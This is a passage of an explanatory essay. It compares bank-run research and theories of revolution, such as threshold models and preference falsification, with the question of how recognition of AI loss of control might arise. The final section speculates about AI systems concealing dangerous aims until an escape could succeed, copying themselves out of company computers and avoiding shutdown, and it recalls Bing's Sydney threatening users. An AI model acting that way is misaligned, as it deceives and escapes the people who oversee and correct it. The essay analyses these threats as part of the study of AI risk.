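These rankings are good, but they don't reliably predict which banks will fail. In the earlier period, a forecaster who accepted false alarms on 10% of the surviving banks could catch 67% of the next year's failures. Of 10,000 banks, about 80 failed in an average year. The forecaster would flag 54 of them, along with about 990 banks that survived, so only about one in twenty flagged banks would fail. Even among banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and noncore funding, only 27% failed within three years.

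Correia and colleagues also examined failures with runs separately, counting a run if deposits fell by more than 7.5% between the bank's last published accounts and its closure. By that measure, 58% of the failures between 1880 and 1934 involved a run, and these failures were almost as predictable as failures in general (84% against 85% at one year). This is strong evidence against sunspots as a common cause of failure, since runs triggered by sunspots should hit banks regardless of their accounts. It does not distinguish panics at weak banks from runs on insolvent ones, because weak accounts would predict both.

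The same scores, averaged over all banks, explain about 40% of the variation in the national failure rate from year to year. The main exception is the Depression, when many more banks failed than their earlier accounts suggested. Failures were also higher than expected in the panic of 1893, but there is little sign of this in most other crises, including 2008.

### Weak or already insolvent

One way to tell whether a failed bank was insolvent or only weak before a run is to look at how much its assets eventually brought in. Suppose a bank owes $85 for every $100 of assets on its books, and the receiver, the official who winds it up, collects $70. If closing the bank did no damage, its assets were worth only $70 before the run, and it was already insolvent. If closure destroyed a fifth of their value, perhaps because the old managers knew the borrowers and the receiver did not, the assets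 had been worth $87.50, so the bank was solvent and the run may have caused it to fail.

Before deposit insurance, receivers of failed banks collected an average of 52% of the book value of assets, and creditors lost money in 81% of failures. Failed banks that had suffered runs did slightly worse than those that had not. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks could account for less than 8% of failures if closure destroyed none of a bank's value, and for 22% if it destroyed about a fifth. Their slides for *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) give a range of 7% to 20%.

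Nobody can observe how much value closure destroyed, so the range depends on an assumption. Also, when hundreds of banks call in loans at once in a general crisis, borrowers fail and property prices drop, so a bank that was solvent a year earlier may be insolvent by the time its own depositors run. The calculation counts that bank as insolvent, even though panic at other banks helped cause its insolvency. Receivers typically took six years to wind up a bank and avoided selling into bad markets, which reduces this problem but can't remove it in a slump as long as the 1930s.

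Federal examiners at the time also rarely blamed runs. They attributed fewer than 20 of the more than 2,000 national bank failures they classified to a run or a shortage of cash. But their classifications are incomplete for 1929 to 1931 and missing for 1932 and 1933, when panic is most likely to have mattered.

### Runs that banks survived

Research on failures leaves out every bank that suffered a run and stayed open. Correia and colleagues looked for those banks by using language models to search 372 million newspaper articles from 1863 to 1934, and identified 3,984 runs on individual banks. About 95% of the events matched when they checked the results against four existing lists of runs, suspensions and failures, although the newspapers covered larger banks better than small ones.

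Runs were more common at weak banks, but strong banks had them too. According to *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, a bank in the weakest tenth had nearly a 1% chance of a run in any year, compared with about 0.25% for strong banks. A bank's condition affected whether it survived a run much more than whether it had one. A run raised the average national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. In the weakest tenth, 59% of the banks that suffered a run failed (the blog gives 63%), while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after one.

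The runs in these records that most resemble Diamond and Dybvig's panic are those that newspapers blamed on false information or confusion. Correia and colleagues found 53 of them at national banks. Roughly six of the banks (11%) failed, and those turned out to have hidden losses. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 4% and 18%, but even 18% is far below the rate for other runs. Most banks survived such runs, as the Toyokawa bank did after a false rumour in 1973.

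Some models of bank runs cannot easily explain why banks survive them. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, and in Goldstein and Pauzner's when the errors in depositors' private information are tiny, a run always ends in failure, because depositors would have no reason to run if they knew the bank would survive. Larger errors allow partial runs that the bank survives, much like the failed currency attacks that Angeletos and colleagues describe. Correia and colleagues think the historical record better fits models in which depositors cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones and bad public news makes them doubt both.

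The events that set off runs support this reading. Runs became more likely after the stock market fell, local business failures rose or other banks in the same city suffered runs. When a run followed a rise in business failures, the bank was more likely to fail, presumably because its own borrowers were in trouble. Failure was less likely when the run followed runs on neighbouring banks, as one would expect if nervous depositors had mistaken sound banks for weak ones.

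Strong banks survived by paying out cash in full view, raising money from their owners or borrowing from other banks. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and reopened, often after examiners had checked its books. Clearinghouses, the local associations through which banks settled payments with one another, lent money or inspected banks in about a tenth of runs.

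A calculation from Correia and colleagues' review shows why this help matters. Suppose a bank owes depositors $90 and holds $10 in cash, so it is solvent if its loans are worth at least $80. If closure would destroy a fifth of the loans' value, a run can bring down the bank even though it is solvent when the loans are worth between $80 and $100. If other banks will lend up to 90% of the loans' value, the upper limit drops to about $89. If they will lend the full value, a solvent bank need not fail.

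Strong banks may have survived runs because owners and other bankers could recognise a sound bank and were willing to support it. That might not hold if they were all in trouble together, so the survival of strong banks doesn't prove that panic was harmless. Runs also hurt the banks that survived. Their deposits and loans each shrank by about 7% of the assets they had held before the run, and the effect lasted more than four years. But manufacturing in the surrounding city fell significantly only when the run was on a weak bank or ended in the bank's failure.

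### Depositors who stayed

If published accounts could be used to predict bank failures, depositors could in principle have predicted them too. Before deposit insurance, depositors who still had money in a bank when it failed lost 34% of it on average, so they had good reason to check. Many stayed even though, in the year before closure, 48% of failing banks already had at least a one-in-five chance of failing within three years, according to the more detailed versions of the *Failing Banks* model.

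Depositors were not being paid for the risk. Correia and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a half of failing banks would have had to offer more than 5% a year in extra interest to keep informed depositors. In a sample of national banks from 1929, essentially none paid such rates. Depositors therefore lacked the high returns that keep traders invested in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. They also did not behave like the depositors in Goldstein and Pauzner's model, who would have run at the first sufficiently bad sign.

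Correia and colleagues explain this by arguing that many depositors were "sleepy", meaning they paid little attention. In the example with $90 of deposits and $10 of cash, the bank can stay open while insolvent if depositors holding $80 never check on it. This resembles Dang and colleagues' idea that people treat safe-looking debt as money and don't inspect it. The difference is that the warning signs were in public accounts, which were easy to obtain, although ordinary savers may have found them hard to interpret.

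Whether depositors stay or leave depends on more than attention. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri found in 2012 that banks with strong ties to their depositors are better able to withstand runs. Other researchers have found that runs by poorly informed depositors are less likely to end in bank failure, which fits the newspaper evidence on false rumours.

Weakness helps to explain where depositors ran in March 2023, as it does for the 1930s, even though deposits were now insured and payments electronic. Silicon Valley Bank and the other banks that failed that month had all suffered large losses on long-term securities. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner traced the runs through payment data and, like several other groups of researchers, found that the banks most exposed to rising interest rates were hit hardest.

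It does not explain the speed. Depositors no longer queue for cash, and a December 2024 post on Liberty Street Economics describes them moving money electronically from a risky bank to a safe one. According to *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, regulators also blamed social media and the concentration of uninsured deposits among connected customers. All three explanations make sense in theory. Electronic payments let depositors move their money sooner after deciding to leave, while social media and personal connections make it more likely that depositors hear the same news together and know that others have heard it. But all three were present in the same runs, so the regulators' diagnosis does not show how much each contributed.

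### What is left for panic to explain

Panic alone explains only a modest share of bank failures, even among those before deposit insurance. The usual reply is that which banks fail depends on their weakness, and coordination among depositors affects only when and how fast they fail. Correia and colleagues accept much of this. They describe many early failures as needing a double trigger of insolvency and a run that exhausted the bank's cash.

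The change in bank failures after the United States introduced deposit insurance supports the claim about timing. Before insurance, deposits in failing banks fell by about 14% on average just before closure, compared with only 2% or 3% in recent decades. With most runs gone, supervisors now largely decide when a bank fails, and they tend to act late, so insolvent banks stay open for longer. After the 2008 crisis, for example, the failure rate did not peak until 2010.

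The newspaper data are a more direct test. A bank's accounts predict whether it will fail much better than whether it will suffer a run. Correia and colleagues could explain runs well only after adding news about the economy and about other banks. In 1929, for example, an observer with the accounts could have made a reasonable list of endangered banks, but would also have needed to know what news was coming and how depositors would react to predict when runs would happen.

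This evidence supports sceptics who doubt that panic commonly destroys healthy banks, but it is consistent with the idea from global games that a weak institution can survive until a small change makes it fail. It does not prove that depositors reacted to one another. Bad news could send a thousand people to the same bank on the same morning because each had separately decided that it was unsafe, and neither newspapers nor balance sheets record what depositors expected others to do. The clearest sign that they did react to one another is that some runs followed runs at other banks in the same city. Banks were more likely to survive those runs.

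## How private doubts turn into open alarm

Depositors who doubt their bank can withdraw their money without telling anyone, but public recognition of a danger depends on what people will say and accept in front of others. Someone who speaks up too early can lose friends, a job or, under some governments, her freedom. Models of how people behave when their social standing or safety is at risk produce long silences and sudden changes much like those in banking.

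### Two crowds that look the same

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others she must see rioting before she joins in. It depends on everything that matters to her, such as anger and fear of arrest. The same idea applies to joining a strike or walking out of a dull lecture.

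Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they will join. One person has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so there is only one rioter. Granovetter expects newspapers to describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

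Surveyors could not distinguish these crowds by their average thresholds, which are 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. More detailed questions might not help either. Granovetter doubts that someone with a threshold of 17% could distinguish it from 15% or 20%.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. If a share r is rioting now, F(r) will be rioting in the next round, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly a hundred, although the average person is no more willing to riot than before.

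Whether a crowd acts also depends on chance. If crowds of a hundred form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. In about another 14%, one person will start and nobody will follow, so a quiet crowd is poor evidence that people in the city are content.

### Public loyalty and private opinion

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derives them from a conflict between reputation and integrity. People gain by publicly siding with whichever party has more support, but they dislike misrepresenting their views. Many give in to social pressure and publicly express views they don't hold, which is called preference falsification.

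In an invented example, siding with the government or the opposition is worth as much as that side's share of public support, from 0 to 1, and complete honesty is worth another 0.8. When everyone else publicly supports the government, a strong opponent gets 1 for feigning loyalty and 0.8 for speaking out, so she keeps quiet. If she expects 10% of people to speak out, both choices are worth 0.9, and if she expects more, she speaks out too. People with milder views gain less from honesty, so they must expect more people to speak out before they do.

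| Private view of the government | Share of people | Speaks out if the opposition is expected to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 35% | 10% |
| Mildly against | 25% | 30% |
| Undecided | 20% | 50% |
| Mildly in favour | 8% | 70% |
| Strongly in favour | 12% | 90% |

In this example, 60% of people privately oppose the government, but everyone publicly supports it. If an event led everyone to expect 9% public opposition, nothing would change. If they expected 11%, the strong opponents, who make up 35% of the population, would speak out, and seeing that many people do so would lead the mild opponents to join them. The undecided and then the mild supporters would follow, until 88% publicly opposed the government and only its strongest supporters still backed it.

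Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. In the example, it is 78 points (88 − 10). This potential can grow for years as private discontent spreads, without any change in what people say in public.

A government can also start the process by becoming less repressive. If full public support made loyalty worth only 0.7 instead of 1, the strong opponents would speak out alone and most of the others would follow. Kuran thinks that easing repression helped set off the French Revolution of 1789 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79.

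Those revolutions surprised even the people who made them. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. In December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. The CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy ended. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia.

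Each opponent of these governments knew her own view but not how many others shared it. Sociologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately share a view or habit but each believes few others do. Granovetter credits the term to Merton and applies it to villagers who use birth control but hide it, so neighbours who would follow their example never learn of it.

A revolution that hardly anyone expected comes to look inevitable afterwards. People speak openly about their old grievances, and many exaggerate how early they turned against the government. Historians then find many causes. Kuran notes that Marxist accounts of 1917 emphasise the strikes of the preceding decades but overlook how much rarer strikes were in the final decade than in the one before. People also expect great events to have great causes, so they discount a small accident that proved decisive.

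Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that nobody had anticipated. These cases show that preference falsification can explain surprise, but not how often hidden discontent leads to revolt. Much of the evidence for that discontent comes from accounts written afterwards, when people who had served the old government had good reason to say they had never believed in it. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran also cites Brexit and Donald Trump's election as surprises. But those were secret ballots, so people could mislead pollsters and then vote as they wished without waiting for anyone else to speak first.

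### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

Half a million East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953, and the state crushed it. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), there were no more mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 |
| 2 October | 20,000 |
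| 9 October | 50,000 to 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 320,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

The first two crowd estimates come from *WE are the People!*, a history of the protests. For 9 October, the Los Angeles Times (1989) gave 50,000 and Swarthmore College gives 70,000. For 23 October, Swarthmore gives 320,000 and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives 250,000. Lohmann dates the peak of the protests to 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

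Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the demonstrations revealed how bad the regime was, which had been partly hidden, and that the regime could not survive the disclosure. In her theory, a protest has the most effect when more people come than expected and when moderates are among them, because everyone discounts the presence of extremists. Later demonstrations had less to reveal, and the protests slowly died out.

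The rising turnout fits a threshold model, because each Monday's crowd could have encouraged people who had stayed at home. But protest was also becoming safer. The police stood aside on 9 and 16 October, state television reported the march on the 16th, and the party leader, Erich Honecker, had resigned by the 23rd. Turnout figures alone don't show how many people joined because others had and how many joined because they no longer feared arrest.

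In Kuran's model, citizens ignore their own effect on the outcome. Lohmann shows that several equilibria are also possible when people take that effect into account. In her example, a revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each privately knows her own cost of joining, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, nobody joins. In another, people join only if their cost is below about 0.04, and the revolt has a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, they join only if their cost is below 0.28, and the chance of success is 57%. As with Diamond and Dybvig's depositors, the same people in the same circumstances could stay quiet or act together.

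### Public events

Would-be protesters also need some assurance that others will turn up. Michael Chwe, whose study of Super Bowl advertising Morris and Shin cite, argues that public events provide this assurance by creating common knowledge. Protesters need to know that enough other people agree with them and also what those people know about one another.

Suppose four colleagues would each complain about a dangerous machine if at least two others did too. Anna knows that Ben and Dora are willing, and the three of them would be enough. But Ben and Dora each know only Anna's and Carl's views, and Anna doesn't know Carl's. If Carl is unwilling, Ben and Dora each know of only one other willing person and will keep quiet, so Anna cannot count on either of them. Everyone is in the same position, so all four stay silent although all are willing.

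If Anna, Ben and Dora instead discussed the machine together, they would complain. Each would still know the views of only two colleagues, but would also know what those two knew. A meeting where all four raised their hands would give the whole group this shared knowledge. In Chwe's account, a demonstration or a broadcast can therefore change what people do even if they learn nothing new from it about the danger. In Lohmann's account, many people do learn something new from the crowd.

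### Copying other people's conclusions

Some people stay calm because the calm of others has convinced them that there is nothing to fear. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if nobody punishes dissent. An informational cascade begins when each person does best to copy those before her, whatever her own evidence suggests.

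Their model can be applied to a reported danger that is equally likely to be real or not. People decide one at a time whether to take a precaution, which costs half of what it would be worth if the danger were real. Each person has private evidence that is right 75% of the time and can see what earlier people did, but not their evidence.

The first person follows her own evidence. The second person follows her own evidence if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose both ignore the danger. The third person has evidence that the danger is real, but given the first two choices, she puts the probability that it is real at only 42%, so she ignores it as well. She would have done so whatever her evidence, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. The fourth person and everyone after therefore ignore the danger too.

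With evidence of this quality, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time and the wrong one 19%. Thirty people who pooled their evidence would hardly ever be wrong. In a cascade, a thousand people acting alike may reflect the evidence of only two, whether they are all calm or all alarmed.

A small amount of public information can break the pattern. Suppose an official report, right only 70% of the time, finds that the danger is real. Someone whose own evidence also points to danger now puts the probability at 62.5% instead of 42%, so she takes the precaution. Someone whose evidence points the other way still doesn't, so people's choices again depend on what they have seen for themselves. This happens no matter how many people had ignored the danger before the report. With an average of one public release per thousand people, each as accurate as a private signal, the chance of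 ending in the correct cascade rises from 81% to 86%. With an average of ten, it rises to 98%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a vague public report released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative to those who follow. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else may copy her, so the group never uses their evidence.

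They cite a New Mexico village as a possible real case of reversal. The share of its farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The corn yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This shows how fast a popular choice can collapse, though farmers who had eaten the corn could judge it without copying anyone.

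Lohmann took the term "informational cascade" from this work but uses it differently. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people's actions stop revealing information once a cascade has begun, whereas by her account the growing crowds in Leipzig revealed a great deal.

### How speaking out differs from a bank run

*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs and political revolutions among the applications of the same model. Both involve strategic complementarity, meaning that a person gains more from acting when others act too, but the participants risk different things and learn from different signs. People can copy each other in an informational cascade without this complementarity, because others' choices affect their beliefs rather than their payoffs.

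| | What each person risks | What she observes | Whether the belief makes itself true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | Her savings | Queues, withdrawals and news | Yes, expecting failure can cause it |
| Preference falsification | Her standing or safety, and her integrity | What others say openly | Only the belief that many will speak out |
| Chwe's public events | Acting without enough company | What happened and who else saw it | Only the belief that others will act |
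| Informational cascade | Making the wrong choice | What others did, but not why | No |

Bank runs also reward going first more than revolts do. A depositor in Diamond's bank who withdraws early gives up some of her return if there is no run, but avoids a possible total loss if there is one. The first person to criticise a government has the least company and faces the greatest danger. Depositors who expect a run therefore race to withdraw, while people who expect a revolt have reason to let others begin, which should make their silence last longer. Near the end of a revolt the incentive reverses, because people who stay loyal too long may suffer under the winners. Kuran believes this fear drew growing numbers of Iranian government workers into the strikes.

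A dam does not become weaker when a whole town believes it is unsafe, as a bank can. The number of people who voice alarm is therefore poor evidence of danger when many are following others, and their earlier silence was poor evidence of safety. A new consensus can also hide dissent. Kuran argues that revolutionary governments persecute their own supporters partly because they suspect that some joined without conviction and would desert as quickly as they joined.

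### Measuring thresholds beforehand

According to Slee's critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), cascade models became one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring. Such models can easily explain any uprising by assuming that enough people had low thresholds, and any failed one by assuming that too few did. The explanation is empty if the only evidence for those thresholds is the outcome itself. Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that inferring them from the order in which people joined is a "tautological procedure".

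Granovetter suggests learning from one group how thresholds vary with personal characteristics, then predicting what another group will do. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated the relationship in 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost exactly right. Granovetter is cautious about the result because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the period began.

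The model can also be tested, and it would fail if nearly everyone had a threshold of 0 or 100%. People would then not be responding to one another, and the model would explain nothing. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain.

A researcher could measure several things before anyone acts:

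- what people say anonymously compared with what they say under their own names
- how many others they think share their view
- what they expect to lose by speaking out
- how many would speak with little or no company

The first of these is possible even in a dictatorship. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research ran anonymous written polls, usually of more than a thousand people, although the samples were not representative by Western standards. Lohmann thinks these polls had little effect on the revolution because most of the public did not know about them.

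Surveys taken after the event are much less reliable. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues questioned 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their chance of success. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded and might have answered differently if it had failed. Opp replies that we can still learn more about the protesters' attitudes from his surveys than from her formal model, which uses no data. Both criticisms seem fair, and asking the same people before and after the revolution would have helped settle the matter.

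Even good measurements might not predict an outcome that depends on one person in a hundred. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group less sensitive to such details and therefore more predictable. In Granovetter's second crowd, for instance, anyone who joined on impulse would be the missing second rioter, and everyone else would then follow, as in the first crowd.

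Kuran hoped that researchers might one day track revolutionary potential with surveys of this kind. He also warned that publishing the results could change that potential, because announcing that it was high might start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one.

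## Whether recognition of AI loss of control would come suddenly

Depositors in a bank run all face the same choice of whether to withdraw, and whether the bank fails depends on how many do. Recognising a loss of control over AI would involve at least four groups, each facing different choices and watching the others as well as the technology.

| Who moves | What moving means | What it could cost them | What they see | Share needed |
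|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Voicing alarm and voting on it | Looking foolish, losing useful products | News, other people's reactions, their own use of AI | Enough voters to worry officials |
| Officials | Issuing warnings, restricting AI | Blame for a false alarm, lost investment, an advantage to rival countries | Company reports, tests, polls, other governments | A majority in a few key governments |
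| Laboratory staff | Speaking openly, refusing work, resigning | Jobs, pay, colleagues' trust | Internal tests and logs, colleagues' silence | One to reveal a problem, many to stop the work |
| Companies | Pausing or slowing development | Revenue and their lead | Their own tests, rivals' conduct | Nearly all the leading developers |

Many of these choices show strategic complementarity, meaning that each party has more reason to act when others do the same. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals a lead, but it loses much less if they all pause too. Managers can dismiss one worried engineer more easily than fifty.

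There is also some evidence that people who think hard about AI risk are influenced by their peers' views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exercise in 2023 with 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and how various events before 2030 would change their estimates. For the sceptics, the most informative event was superforecasters as a group changing their minds. Their median estimate was 1% if that happened and 0.02% if it did not. For the worried experts, the most informative event was a change of mind among respected researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

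Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change mainly as a sign of new information, rather than follow their peers to fit in. That is closer to an informational cascade than to preference falsification.

### Where the comparison with a bank fails

Fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, but believing that people have lost control of AI does not make AI systems uncontrollable. So recognition need not come when people actually lose control. It could come years too late, or people could panic over an incident that posed no wider danger.

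Recognition may reduce the danger. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the 2023 exercise, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had received attention from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. If they were right, a warning may later look exaggerated because people acted on it.

The incentives differ too. A depositor who runs early keeps her money, whereas an engineer who resigns in protest still faces the same danger as everyone else. If her protest leads to better safeguards, people who kept quiet benefit just as much. In the regime-change game, only attackers are rewarded when the regime falls. If everyone received the reward, each person would do best to leave the attack to others, unless she thought her taking part might decide the outcome. Speaking out about AI therefore resembles dissent under a hostile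 government more than a bank run.

The share of people who must be worried to set off a collective reaction is also harder to define than in a bank run, because one head of government can matter more than a million voters. When a bank fails, a receiver eventually finds out what its assets were worth. There is no equivalent for an AI incident, so people may never agree on whether anyone had lost control.

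### The case for a sudden shift

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so in 98% of groups. But in five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough, so the students must have been holding one another back.

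Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

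He predicts there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. People can also explain away each advance in AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that chess took less general intelligence than they had thought. Some scientists say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with existing tools, but by then it would be almost here.

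Yudkowsky argues that recognition will come late or not at all, but part of his argument explains how it could come suddenly. He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone shared their estimate of when AGI would arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then act readily, doubt about other people, rather than about AI, is holding them back. If many people are in that position, a public event that removed their doubt about one another could prompt them all to act at once. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such an event in time. Language models have since become fluent in conversation, and people still disagree about how near AGI is, which fits his prediction. However, his essay is about the arrival of AGI, and evidence of lost control might be harder to dispute. If engineers caught a system copying itself out of a company's computers, that would be more concrete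 evidence than a victory at chess.

Speaking first can damage a person's standing, even among people who share the concern. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, to declare an emergency. The author later retracted the post, apologised and told readers to take this into account when judging the author's opinions in future. Staff at AI laboratories have more to lose. Like the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, they may also profit from staying while unsure how many colleagues share their doubts.

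Outsiders rarely see the evidence themselves, because testing an advanced model takes access, expertise and computing power, and companies hold most of the records. Officials may therefore rely on summaries, much as lenders in Gorton and Ordonez's model accept land as collateral without inspecting it. Modest bad news could lead many officials to investigate at once and find problems that had built up over years.

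AI systems may also hide evidence that they are dangerous. A system capable of planning an escape from human control would have reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. If so, few systems would make an attempt that was serious enough to frighten people but still failed. The argument is weaker if systems differ widely in their aims and competence, since some would make poor attempts and get caught. But companies would then fix only the failures they could see, so incidents would become rarer even if the danger had not diminished.

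### The case for a gradual shift

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) replies that people seldom escape danger by waiting for an alarm, even in a fire. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings and the participant surrounded by actors still stays in the room. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, but respond quickly when someone in a safety vest tells them to go. Grace thinks alarms work mostly by waking people up or alerting those who have seen no sign of fire, and partly through the authority behind them.

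She also doubts that embarrassment explains the original experiment. Students who had ignored the smoke said they had decided it was harmless. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people reacted less to an emergency when others could see it too, even if the others could not see their response.

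People who are hiding their fear of AI may act once they learn that others share it. But people in an informational cascade aren't hiding any alarm, so they would need new evidence about the danger itself before they acted.

In Grace's account, groups usually respond to an ambiguous danger step by step. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, perhaps a little more anxiously, and a third goes to look. Concern grows or fades as they compare impressions, and each person who takes the danger seriously makes it easier for the next to do the same. She points out that people became worried about climate change, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA research without, as far as she knows, any single event that convinced everyone. She doesn't rule out such an event for AI, but she doesn't think a response depends on it.

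The process she describes need not end in agreement. Once a concern becomes a mark of political allegiance, people feel free to express it or mock it, depending on their side. Recognition of AI risk could then rise quickly within one party without spreading beyond it.

Officials might also act without a disaster, because losing control of AI would threaten them as well as the public. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Widespread job losses could also build support for restricting AI without any loss-of-control incident. At least one long-standing participant in the debate reports that concern about AI grew for more than 15 years, then began growing very fast at the start of 2026. Either a steady accumulation or the beginning of a sudden shift could produce that pattern.

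Recognition could be gradual in private and sudden in public. Suppose each of ten incidents convinces 5% of those not yet convinced that AI is slipping out of control. The share who believe this rises smoothly to 30% after seven incidents and 40% after ten. If everyone says what they think, open concern rises at the same pace. If people speak only after a published poll shows that at least 30% agree with them, open concern stays at zero through the sixth incident and jumps to 30% after the seventh.

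### The case for no recognition

A near miss can reassure people, but the gradual account assumes that incidents make them more worried. The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person can see an AI system's failed attempt to deceive its users as a sign of what a better system might do, while another sees it as a minor bug that engineers have already fixed.

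Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and turned them into jokes and songs. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and the behaviour lost its novelty. Gwern compares this reaction with arguments that Cold War near misses prove nuclear war was never likely, since no city was destroyed. He also cites the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents, in which workers get used to a fault because it has not yet caused harm.

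A near miss with AI, like a currency's survival of a speculative attack, is reassuring only if little has changed since. AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a harmless failure last year is weak evidence about the next system.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating warning shots, meaning two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths, in two versions that produced quite different results. Online discussions sometimes report that sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% after such a series, which seems to show that even a deadly incident would barely change their minds. But the 0.25% figure comes from a separate question labelled simply "warning shot".

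| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median estimate if it happens | If it does not | Worried experts' median estimate if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning shot" | 0.25% | 0.10% | 32% | 22% |
| Escalating warning shots, first version | 0.32% | 0.10% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots, second version | 1.30% | 0.10% | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |

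The changes were small partly because the sceptics started so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. But this does not fully explain their answers. The median sceptic gave the first version of escalating warning shots only a 0.2% chance of happening. If it happened, she could have raised her estimate as high as 50% without contradicting herself, yet the median rose only to 0.32%.

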